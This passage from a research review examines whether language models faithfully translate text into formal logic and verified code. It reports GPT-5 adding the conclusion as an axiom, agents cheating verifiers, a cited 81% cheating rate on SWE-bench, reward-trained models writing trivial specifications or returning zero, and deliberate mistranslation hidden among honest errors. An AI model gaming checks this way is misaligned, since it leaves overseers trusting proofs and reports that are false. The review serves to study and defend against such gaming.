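Newer models have nearly closed this gap. With the same method, GPT-5.2 reached 94% and Gemini 3 Flash 96%. However, the filter works only when exactly one of the listed answers is known to be right. This is true of exam questions, but an employee's question about a leave policy has no listed answers.

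### Correct code, wrong specification

Software is a more demanding test because a specification has to cover every input a program might receive. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The specifications were for Verus, a tool that checks programs written in Rust. Each had one part describing which inputs are valid and another describing which outputs are correct for them.

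One of their examples is a program that searches a sorted list for the first place where a number occurs. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from zero. A careless specification might require only that the program return a position containing 20, so Verus could certify a program that returns position 3. A specification can also be too strict. One that requires each number to be larger than the one before would reject this list, which is a valid input.

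Agarwal and colleagues checked the specifications against the site's official tests and against "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. A specification passed only if it gave the right verdict on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open-weight models passed on between 21.5% and 25.5%.

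The models often understood the problems they specified incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one correct output. The model wrote correct Python code for 153 of them. So programming skill is a poor guide to whether a model's specifications are faithful, and a reviewer who sees good code next to a bad specification can't infer that the model got the specification wrong on purpose.

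Many of the faulty specifications were too permissive. On 19% of all problems, GPT-5.3 Codex's specification accepted everything it should have but also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output, compared with about 5% for Gemini. Testing with examples of correct behaviour would never expose this kind of fault. Reading the specification may not expose it either. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it passed 49.

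### What happens when the wording changes

A faithful translator should turn two sentences that mean the same thing into equivalent formulas. Moore and Shah (2026), in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, had GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe formal mathematical statements in English and translate those descriptions back into formal code. Rewording often helped. On undergraduate problems, the share of Claude's Lean translations that compiled on the first attempt rose from 37% with the original English to 47% with Claude's own wording, while GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly, from 10% to 7%. Moore and Shah measured meaning mainly by how many words and symbols a translation shared with a reference version, which is a weak test because equivalent formulas can look very different.

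Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, later changed one feature of a sentence at a time, for example replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and checked whether the Lean translations of the two versions were provably equivalent. Across four models, including GPT-5.4, only 19–56% of pairs were. But in most of the failures, at least one translation didn't compile, often because the model had used a name that doesn't exist in Lean's library. When both compiled, they were usually equivalent, so rewording seldom changed the meaning without also causing a visible error.

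Models are much less reliable when the text contains something unexpected. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a single number, symbol or step in written proofs and had seven models translate the results. For example, a changed proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 16, and a faithful translation should keep the 16 so that Lean can detect the error. When the output contained either the original or the changed number or symbol, five of the seven models restored the original about 90% of the time or more. Two systems built for translating proofs did so less often, but still more than half the time.

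The models reproduced changes to the theorem more often than changes to its proof, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still restored the original theorem in 73–86% of cases. It may have memorised these problems, which come from well-known benchmarks, or inferred the intended statement.

The model's unintentional errors tended to replace the text's actual meaning with a more typical one. In a contract, the same kind of error could turn an unusual clause into the standard one.

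### Errors in the answer keys

Some of the measured errors come from faults in the benchmarks. Ni and colleagues found faults in 9 of the law-school test's 230 questions. One question didn't match its text, and eight had the wrong answer marked as correct. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96%, which is about ten misses, so faulty labels could account for many of them. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems among the 203 they used from FOLIO, the expert-written logic set. In four of them, one premise is that James works in the lab and another is that he doesn't. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) provides corrected annotations for FOLIO and for a larger synthetic set.

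Mistranslation is a bigger problem in formal mathematics. The widely used miniF2F benchmark has 488 problems, mostly from school competitions, and gives each in an English and a formal version. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the two versions for more than half of the problems. *ReForm* (2025) introduced ConsistencyCheck, a set of 859 formal statements that experts had compared with the original text. Human experts had made errors of meaning in up to 38.5% of the statements they wrote.

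Human translation is therefore not an error-free standard for judging a model's errors. A model's score can also fall because it translated the English faithfully and the reference version didn't.

### How much cover do these errors give?

Translators have improved a great deal. In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that OpenAI's Codex translated 38 of 150 competition problems (25%) perfectly. The best results above are 78% for specifications and 96% for logic puzzles. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, since people judged the 2022 translations by reading them, while the later ones had to pass tests or give the right answer. A verifier's feedback also helped the newer models in one case, and repeated attempts helped in the other.

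A rough calculation shows that deliberate mistranslations become easier to detect as a model's honest error rate falls. Suppose a model writes 1,000 specifications and deliberately distorts 15 that it would otherwise have got right. If its honest error rate is 22%, an auditor who could identify every wrong specification would expect 220 and find 235. That total typically varies by about 13 in either direction by chance, so the extra 15 wouldn't stand out. At an honest error rate of 2%, the auditor would expect 20 and find 35, when chance typically accounts for a difference of only about 4. Someone could also investigate each of so few wrong specifications.

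The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the honest error rate and can find the errors. Both get harder if people stop checking translations because the translator is nearly always right.

How easily a deliberate mistranslation passes for an honest error also depends on its type. The solver rejects a formula that won't run, and a reversed negation in a short rule is easy to spot. A missing assumption or a specification that accepts slightly too much is much easier to pass off as an honest error, because honest models regularly produce both.

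Better models should make these mistakes less often, and the systems tested are not the newest. But better models won't settle disagreements like the one between the annotators, so a deliberate choice in translating a contract could still pass for a reasonable reading.

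## Do models bend the translation to reach a result they were asked for?

In the most direct experiment so far, Kim and colleagues tested whether formalization gaming happens and what triggers it. Two models from 2025 rarely distorted a translation to prove an answer they had been told to prove. But in a second stage, when one of them, GPT-5, had to finish a proof from a formal statement it was meant to leave unchanged, it often added its own axioms.

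### Asking for a proof in both directions

Of the 303 problems, 203 came from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, whose yes-or-no questions take three to five steps of reasoning. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated each problem into Lean 4 and tried to prove the result. They did this three times per condition, and each time they could revise code that didn't compile, for up to three attempts.

In three of the four conditions, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in a single pass. In one, the model could answer True, False or Uncertain, and the prompt included a worked example of each. In another, the prompt named an answer and told the model to prove it or report Failure. In the third, the prompt also named an answer, but added a hint that the problem was particularly challenging and that "a straightforward literal translation of the premises may not be sufficient". This prompt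 left out the example of a model reporting Failure, although the model could still do so.

Whenever the prompt named an answer, Kim and colleagues ran the problem twice, once asking for True and once for False. Suppose the premises are that every manager can approve leave and that Anna can approve leave, and the question is whether Anna is a manager. The premises don't determine the answer. A model told to prove True could reverse the first premise, so that anyone who can approve leave is a manager. A model told to prove False could add axioms that Anna is a contractor and that no contractor is a manager. Lean would accept both proofs. But a statement and its negation can't both follow from consistent premises, so if both proofs succeed, either the premises conflict or at least one translation is unfaithful.

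This test misses a model that distorts the translation in only one direction. Kim and colleagues therefore also flagged every proof that compiled but led to a wrong answer of True or False. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the flagged formal statements with the English.

### Most of the time, the models gave up

Most of the single-pass outputs compiled. When the models could choose their answer, 94–98% of their True and False verdicts were right.

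When told to prove something that didn't follow, the models usually reported Failure. About 65% of the FOLIO conclusions aren't labelled True, so a perfect and honest model would report Failure on about that share of problems when told to prove True. GPT-5 reported Failure on 66% without the hint and 62% with it.

The judge classified 124 wrong answers from the single-pass conditions:

| Condition | Wrong answers | Faithful translation | Unfaithful translation | Unfaithful share |
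|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 35 | 31 | 4 | 11% |
| Assigned answer | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20% |
| Assigned answer with hint | 49 | 32 | 17 | 35% |

Of the 124 wrong answers, 95 (77%) came from faithful translations. A valid proof from a faithful translation can't give a wrong answer unless the premises contradict one another. These 95 cases therefore point to faulty problems, ambiguous questions or mistakes by the judge, not to a translator forcing a result.

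The number of unfaithful translations doubles from the first row to the second and again in the third. The first doubling means little, because the models attempted every problem twice as often when the prompt named an answer. The hint may have had a real effect. Kim and colleagues compare the hint condition's 34.7% with 16.0% for the other two conditions combined, but the assigned-answer condition alone, at 20%, is a fairer comparison. With so few cases, the gap between 34.7% and 20% could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the missing example of Failure, rather than the hint, could have caused it.

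It is also debatable whether some of the 29 unfaithful translations were unfaithful. In 11 of them, the model added common knowledge that the premises left out, which is what LINC's translator should have done in the Harry example. Only two of the 29 stated the conclusion as an axiom.

The two-direction test gave a similar result. On FOLIO, each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 problems, mostly because eight problems in that set are faulty. Without those eight, only four cases remained, all from GPT-5 with the hint.

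On Multi-LogiEval, the count was between 3 and 11, and many of those questions were ambiguous. One was "Alex got sunburnt, then was the weather sunny?" The premises imply that the weather was sunny and that Alex did not get burnt. The answer is yes if the question means "if Alex got burnt, was it sunny?" and no if it means "did Alex get burnt, and was it sunny?" Across both sets, Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between runs with and without the hint.

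### What GPT-5 did with a locked formal statement

The fourth condition split the work into two stages. In the first, the model translated the premises and the conclusion, with instructions not to predict the answer, and left a placeholder for the proof. In the second, the same model received this formal statement along with the original English and had to replace the placeholder with a proof. The prompt prohibited changes to the axioms or the theorem, but nothing else prevented them, because the model had to write out the whole file again.

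GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 second-stage runs. DeepSeek-R1 added one axiom and altered another. Kim and colleagues set aside two of GPT-5's cases because the problems were faulty, and the judge sorted the other 105:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
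| An axiom that contradicted the others | 12 |
| Something else unfaithful | 2 |
| A faithful axiom | 2 |

GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly as a last resort. On the 73 problems where it added them in some runs but not in others, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, and the runs without them took 1.31.

Answers also got worse when the models worked in two stages. On FOLIO problems whose correct answer is Uncertain, GPT-5 gave a definite answer 13 times over three runs when it did everything in one pass and chose its own answer, and 90 times when it worked in two stages. DeepSeek-R1's count rose from 12 to 55. Since DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms in the second stage, its errors must have come mostly from its first-stage translations.

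### Two ways round the same gap

One FOLIO problem, Case 177, shows the difference between the two models. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Here is how each model translated the two sentences, with the notation slightly simplified:

```
GPT-5
  premise:     WonMostMedalsInLocation(US, Tokyo)
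  conclusion:  WonMostMedalsInEvent(US, LastOlympics)

DeepSeek-R1
  premise:     WonMostMedals(US, LastOlympic)
  conclusion:  WonMostMedals(US, LastOlympic)
```

GPT-5 represented the place and the event separately, as the English does. The proof then needed a rule that if an event took place somewhere and a country won the most medals there, that country won the most medals at the event. GPT-5 didn't write this rule. In the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom, which made the proof succeed, but it still answered Uncertain. A pipeline that recorded only whether Lean accepted the file would have counted this as a proof, but one that used GPT-5's answer would not. Not all of the 107 cases are therefore false verdicts.

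DeepSeek-R1 had already closed the gap in the first stage by translating the premise as a statement about the Games. Its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, contains the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The model used the reading anyway, proved the conclusion from an identical axiom and answered True.

The right answer is True, and most people would take "in Tokyo" to mean "at the Tokyo Games". Huang and Deng's test compares verdicts, so it counts DeepSeek-R1's translation as faithful. Kim and colleagues call it unfaithful because the formula no longer matches the premise's meaning. The trace shows that the model had identified how its reading would affect the proof, but not that it chose the reading for that reason. The judge model didn't flag the translation, and comparing the files from the two stages wouldn't have helped,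 because DeepSeek-R1 changed nothing between them.

### How much the experiment can rule out

The judge missed other distortions too, including a changed predicate in Case 41. The conclusion there concerns "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created, but DeepSeek-R1 used a predicate called Adores. In its trace, the model interpreted the phrase as designs adored by Max and concluded that the answer was Uncertain, yet it answered True. The right answer was False. Nobody had asked for a particular answer, so this looks more like confusion than gaming, but the judge would probably miss the same substitution if a model made it on purpose.

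When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand, they found six errors it had missed and some equivalent formulas it had wrongly flagged. They also looked mainly at wrong answers, contradictory proofs and altered axioms. They could have caught a distorted translation that led to the expected answer only if it was in the sample of correct answers they inspected.

They conclude that there is no evidence of systematic gaming in single-pass work. This is convincing for crude gaming by these two models on short puzzles. A model that wrote whatever axioms it needed could have proved every answer it was assigned, but these models reported Failure on 40–76% of such problems. The evidence against subtle distortion is much weaker.

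The two-stage design may also have caused some of the behaviour it uncovered. The second-stage prompt asked for complete code with a valid proof even when the conclusion didn't follow, which was the case for about 65% of the FOLIO problems. Its only worked example was a successful proof. The model could answer Uncertain at the end, but it couldn't go back and correct a poor first-stage translation. It also had the English text, so it could see when the formal statement lacked something the text implied. An engineer in that position might also add an axiom, but usually wouldn't add the conclusion itself as one.

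### Newer models

There seems to be no published replication with models from 2026. The closest test is in *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), which used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its system looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. One agent translates the description into Lean without seeing the tests, a second translates the tests, and a third connects the two translations. Lean then checks whether the translated description fails any of the translated tests.

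A model that bent its translations to find conflicts would also find them in sound tasks. Claude Opus 5 reported a conflict in 3.4% of 349 sound tasks, Claude Fable 5 in 4.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.0% and Kimi K3 in 12.0%. An expert also audited 60 proofs of conflict, 15 per model, from tasks that did contain a conflict. The expert judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 proofs from the two Claude models were faithful, and four of the six spurious ones came from Kimi K3.

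In one of the audited examples, the verdict was right but the proof didn't support it. The task's description required an operation to succeed, while the altered test required an error. The Lean translation had no way to represent an error, so the connecting code marked the test as failed. Lean would have accepted the same proof whatever the test required. Biyani and Dvijotham blame the translation's lack of vocabulary for errors and don't suggest that the model was gaming the task.

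The same paper reports a much higher cheating rate, 81%, for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, the collection of coding tasks that the experiment drew on. The difference may be that a coding agent has to make the tests pass, whereas SpecGuard's agents could return "inconclusive", and did so on 21–35% of the altered tasks. Similarly, the models in Kim and colleagues' experiment mostly gave up when they had an easy way to do so, but GPT-5 invented axioms when the prompt insisted on a finished proof. This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment has yet varied only whether the model can give up.

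*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a task where the incentive to bend the translation was more obvious. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a specification for each of 500 real software issues, together with code that a verifier had to accept as meeting it. The model could have made this easier by writing a weak specification or adding a false axiom. Averaged over three verification tools, 56% of the specifications passed an audit by other models.

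False axioms were rare, at 5% or less with every tool, and few specifications were loose enough to accept buggy code for the functions they covered. The most common fault, found in 37–52% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the issue called for. Such omissions make verification easier, but honest translators leave things out too. In a related test, the model wrote both a specification and a fix. The specification failed the audit in 92% of cases where the fix didn't work and in 51% where it did. The model may have misunderstood the issue and so got both wrong, or it may have trimmed the specification to suit a poor fix.

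### Cheating when someone else wrote the statement

Reports of outright cheating come mostly from work where people supply the formal statement and the model only has to satisfy it. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes how a model can alter the statement, for instance by adding assumptions that make it easier to prove, or rely on an unjustified axiom. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that agents "sometimes try to cheat" the test setup so that an unfinished proof counts as a success. Training can encourage cheating, and *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists nine cheating patterns from a prover that had learned to exploit its reward.

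In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how often this happens. They gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications to prove. Their grading program copied each agent's work into a fresh version of the project, which discarded any change to a specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, proved about 87% of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs. The grader rejected its work on 14% of the rest as cheating, or about 2% of all specifications.

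That figure probably overstates the dishonesty. Across all agents, the grader rejected 368 results for depending on untrusted axioms, and most of these used a legitimate Lean shortcut that runs a calculation outside the kernel. In one project, 28 of GPT-5.5's results failed for this reason.

Another submission, from the benchmark's development, is harder to excuse. The agent had to write a function that finds the length of the shortest route through a network, and prove it correct. For the proof, it defined the function as whatever number satisfies the specification, which made the function correct by definition. It then attached an ordinary route-finding algorithm to run in the function's place. The algorithm gave the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 test networks, but the proof didn't cover it. The specification was faithful and the agent hadn't changed it, so someone who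 checked only the specification would have found nothing wrong.

### Do agents attack the proof checker itself?

A model could also look for a bug in Lean. Users of a Lean forum discussed a reasoning trace from a system card, the safety report that the AI company Anthropic publishes with a model (Lean Zulip, 2025). Someone had asked the model to prove a theorem that it believed was false, and it reasoned that Lean couldn't prove it. One user imagined a later model that could fool the checker.

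By August 2026, *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) stated that language models had already found bugs in Lean's kernel and used them to cheat. Breitner, who works on Lean, agrees that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year, but he disagrees about the cheating. He wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone had explicitly asked it to, "only publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. This is one expert's observation, not a survey, but it distinguishes the well-established ability to find bugs from the inclination to use them unasked.

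*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports the nearest thing to a counterexample. At least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only because a bug, since fixed, let a Lean command report success when there was no kernel-checked theorem. This doesn't show that the model was looking for a bug, because a prover that tries many proofs can find one by chance.

A translator that writes its own axioms can state the conclusion as an axiom, as GPT-5 did, so it doesn't need a bug to reach that conclusion.

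## Does training on final results teach models to distort the translation?

In the experiments described so far, researchers changed a model's instructions. Developers can also train the model, and they often reward it only for the final result, such as a right answer or a proof that the solver accepts. A distorted translation that leads to that result gets the same reward as a faithful one. Several research groups have found that models trained this way learn distorted translations, although most of them were small models.

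### Right answers from wrong programs

The problem is older than chatbots. Writing out the correct formula for thousands of questions is expensive, so many researchers trained semantic parsers on questions paired only with their answers. Suppose a parser has to answer "How many people work in Oslo?" from a staff list, and the right answer is 3. Here are two programs it might write:

```
count the rows where City = Oslo
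count the rows where Department = Sales
```

If the sales department also has three people, both programs give 3 and earn the reward. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) calls the second kind of program "spurious" because it gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

A spurious program can also crowd out the correct one. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The standard method strengthens a rewarded output in proportion to how often the model already produces it. If the untrained parser writes the sales program nine times as often as the Oslo program, the sales program gets about nine times as much reinforcement. Guu and colleagues responded by making their parser try more varied programs and by spreading the reinforcement more evenly among the programs that gave the right answer.

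More data also helps. Another staff list might have five people in Oslo and two in sales, and the sales program would then get no reward. But more data of the same kind won't help if the wrong translation gives the right answer every time.

### Counting the wrong meanings

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) calls this harder case a reasoning shortcut. It arises in systems where a neural network turns an image into symbols and a fixed rule computes the answer from them. Developers usually have the correct answers for their training images but not the correct symbols. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as learned symbols that fit the training answers as well as possible but don't have the intended meaning.

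Suppose a system sees two images, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and has to say whether the digits differ. A neural network reads the digits, and the exclusive-or (XOR) rule answers yes if they are different. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the system will still get every answer right.

Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting such solutions. Let g be the true pair of digits, α(g) the pair that the network reports, and β the rule. The network fits the training data perfectly whenever

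β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The count assumes that the images are clear enough to determine the digits, and that the digits determine the answer. There are four possible pairs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The network could map each pair to any of the four, which makes 256 possible assignments. To keep the answer right, it has to map matching digits to 00 or 11, and differing digits to 01 or 10. That leaves two choices for each pair, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments fit perfectly. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the training data never includes the pair 11, the network can map it to any pair, and the number of perfect fits rises to 32.

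The remedies work by ruling out assignments. The table shows how many assignments remain in the XOR example for four of the remedies that Marconato and colleagues analyse. The counts include the correct assignment, so a count of 1 means no shortcut is left.

| Remedy | What it requires | Network reads both images together | Network reads each image separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 16 | 2 |
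| Different pairs must get different symbols | No extra labels | 4 | 2 |
| Also train on "Are both digits 1?" | Answers to a second question | 4 | 1 |
| Label the digits themselves | People to write the labels | 1 | 1 |

Having the network read one image at a time, as in the last column, is also a remedy, because it then can't mix up the two images. Neither this restriction nor the requirement for different symbols prevents the network from swapping 0 and 1, but adding a second question or a single labelled image of a 1 does.

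In real tasks, developers may not have a second question that uses the same symbols, and labelling symbols takes people's time. In their experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased datasets, and they found no remedy that worked widely. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) still lists finding an effective remedy that doesn't need significant labelling as an open problem.

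A shortcut does no damage as long as the rule stays the same. Both papers use the example of a self-driving car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. The car can learn to report pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly, because it has to stop for both. But if an engineer reuses the network in an ambulance, with an added rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at a pedestrian.

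Formal verification wouldn't catch this. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be useless if the symbol doesn't become true when a person is present.

The bank from the earlier example could have the same problem. It refuses applicants who have a low income and no guarantor, and it also refuses applicants with a recent default, so a translator that learned only from past approvals and refusals could record one reason as the other. The bank would notice only when it changed its policy on defaults or when an applicant asked for the reason.

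A large language model has already learned fairly well what "pedestrian" and "default" mean, so it is much less likely than an untrained network to swap them. But a reward based on the final answer doesn't favour keeping that knowledge intact. In one experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, a system learned good symbols for one task and quickly lost them when trained on a second, because a shortcut satisfied both tasks.

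*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder way to satisfy a rule, in which networks meet "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. The rule then holds without the network ever learning what Q means. Language models rewarded by a program verifier have learned a similar trick.

### A model that returned zero

For the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has preconditions, which define what inputs a program may receive, and postconditions, which define what must be true of its output. The model had to write code that met specifications taken from a dataset.

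The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581. Code that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so the average reward is not the share of programs that passed. Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out tasks, which the training software had logged at each checkpoint, and found that they had become short and repetitive.

One of the five was a programming puzzle called Cowbell Packing. The specification required only that the result be zero or more, and the model's whole program was:

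```
result := 0;
```

In another task, the program had to return the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined the area with a helper function that contained the formula, and the model simply called that function.

Tan calls this "specification hacking", but someone else wrote the faulty formal version of each puzzle, and the model met it exactly without changing it. Calling the helper function is arguably what a sensible programmer would do. Returning zero is harder to defend as a solution to the puzzle, but the verifier correctly accepted it.

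Five tasks are enough to show that the model exploited weak specifications, but not how much of the rise in reward came from doing so. Tan's next experiment gives a rough idea. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny tasks on their difficulty, how faithful their specifications were, and how much of the solution the specifications gave away. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS, the source for the first experiment. That was the lowest share of any source.

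On the filtered tasks, the average reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much reward came from exploiting bad specifications, because other changes could also have lowered the score. The filter also removed easy tasks, the new set drew on seven more sources, and the model had to answer in a different format.

However, training on the better tasks raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 5.4% to 31.1% for a larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times.

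Tan's result matters for a translation pipeline mainly because of where the faulty specifications came from. If one model translates a request into a specification and a second model writes the code, the second can exploit any looseness in the specification, even if neither model distorts anything on purpose.

### When the model writes the specification

The translator in a pipeline writes the formal statement, so the closest evidence comes from models trained to do the same. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write formal specifications for finished Dafny programs, first on 3,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning. One version of the reinforcement learning rewarded specifications that compiled and that the verifier accepted for the given program.

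The safest way to earn that reward is to write a specification that requires less, since every program meets a specification that requires nothing. To counter this, Yan and colleagues added a reward for strength in a second version. The model earned it if Dafny could prove that its specification was at least as strong as a reference specification, meaning it allowed at least the same inputs and guaranteed at least as much about the output. The table shows the results for their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, on 512 held-out programs.

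| Training | Accepted by the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Plus reward for verification | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Plus rewards for verification and strength | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding verification alone raised the pass rate by about 30 percentage points but the share of strong specifications by only 3. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would choose the second model, although the third wrote far more specifications worth proving. Yan and colleagues also found that the share of strong specifications kept falling during training under the verification reward.

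One of their examples is a program that finds a princess, marked "p", in a square grid. Here are the three postconditions, put into words:

```
Reference:             the returned position is inside the grid and contains "p"
Verification reward:   each coordinate is at least -1 and less than the grid's size
Strength reward:       if neither coordinate is -1, the position contains "p";
                       if both are -1, there is no "p" in the grid
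```

The second of these contains nothing false, and a reader could easily take it for a routine range check, but a program that always returned the top left corner would meet it. The third is better than the reference because it also covers a grid without a princess.

Other specifications were padding. One model specified that 500 is at most 5,000 and that "abc" equals "abc". Both statements are true whatever the program does, so they are trivial to prove.

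Yan and colleagues later examined 115 failures of a smaller, three-billion-parameter model. They classed 60 specifications as too weak, 51 as impossible to verify and only 4 as trivial. Three of the trivial ones had the postcondition "true", which any output satisfies. The model had been trained with the strength reward, which is zero for a trivial specification, so these figures don't show how often a model would cheat outright by writing one if the developer rewarded verification alone.

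The 60 weak specifications are a bigger concern for anyone reviewing a translator's work. A reviewer can spot a postcondition of "true" at once, and a simple filter could reject it. But to notice that a plausible specification leaves something out, the reviewer has to know what it should contain. Honest translators also leave things out, as the tests on contracts and programming puzzles showed, and Yan and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the difficulty of the task.

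### Why an empty specification can look attractive

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, work on the same task and explain how a model could get stuck writing empty specifications. Their reward has four parts, and a model can earn each one only after earning those before it:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier accepts it | 0.30 |
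| The specification rejects wrong outputs | up to 0.50 |

For the last part, Huang and colleagues run the program, replace its outputs with wrong ones, and measure the share of wrong outputs that the specification rules out.

If a model makes a serious attempt at a specification but the verifier can't prove it, the attempt earns 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. If the model writes the postcondition "true" instead, the verifier accepts it. That postcondition rejects no wrong outputs, so it earns 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50. A model that often fails at serious attempts would therefore score higher by giving up on them, and it could take a long time to rediscover specifications that are both meaningful and provable.

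Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving a reward of zero to empty specifications and to the precondition "false", which permits no inputs and so makes any claim about the output true. A model also gets zero if it changes the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

No experiment tested the penalty separately, so its effect is unknown. The other parts were tested on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs that the model's specifications rejected fell from 22% to 19%. Without the reward for verification, that share rose to 29%, but the verifier accepted fewer specifications than before reinforcement learning began, because the model had learned to write strong specifications that it couldn't prove. In both cases, the model improved on the measure that was still rewarded at the expense of the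 other.

A reference specification can also be part of the problem. One program in the study searches a list for a name and reports whether it found it. The reference required only that any match the program reported was real, so a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. Huang and colleagues also trained a model with a strength reward like Re:Form's. The model added a condition about the first item in the list, which made its specification stronger than the reference. That earned it the full reward, so it had no further incentive to cover the rest of the list. Its specification missed three of the eight wrong outputs in the test, all where the name came later in the list. Under SpecRL's graded reward, the model could still have earned more by ruling out those three.

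Even so, the improvement was modest. On a harder set of programs, the specifications from SpecRL's seven-billion-parameter model rejected 24% of wrong outputs on a single attempt, up from 18% before reinforcement learning. Those from GPT-5.1, with no special training, rejected 20%.

In both studies, the model also described a program that already existed, so the researchers could compare its specification with what the program did. As Huang and colleagues point out, this measures how closely a specification matches the code, not how closely it matches what anyone wanted the code to do. If the program has a bug, the specification must describe the bug exactly to get a perfect score. Most translators can't be checked this way. A model that translates a contract or a customer's request, for example, has no program to compare with, so a developer who wants to reward faithful translation needs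 another standard.

### Making dishonesty cost more than failure

When people supply the specification, a developer can check whether the model changed it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built their scoring rule around such a check in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. Their models received a fixed specification, wrote either the proof alone or both the code and the proof, and could use the verifier for up to 20 turns.

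The score starts with a number called Ω (omega), between 0 and 1. A verifier breaks a specification down into separate conditions to prove, and Ω is the weighted share that the model's work satisfies. Ma and colleagues count these conditions before the model starts, so it can't raise its share by adding easy ones. An audit then looks for two kinds of cheating. One part compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause. The other looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof. The score is:

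The score is Ω, minus 1 if the specification changed, minus 3 if the proof relies on a forbidden assumption, and plus 2 if the work passes both the verifier and the audit.

This produces a fixed order:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
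| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

Suppose a model has satisfied 60% of the conditions and can't prove the last postcondition. If it submits the work as it is, it scores 0.6. If it deletes that postcondition, the verifier will accept the rest, but the score is at most 0. If it tells the verifier to assume the postcondition, the score is at most −2, which is worse than submitting nothing.

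Ma and colleagues' rule gives a model a reason to submit honest partial work. If the reward depended only on the verifier's verdict, that work would earn nothing, and both kinds of cheating would earn full marks. As described in the previous section, GPT-5 faced a similar choice when it had to finish a proof from a formal statement that didn't support one, and it often added axioms.

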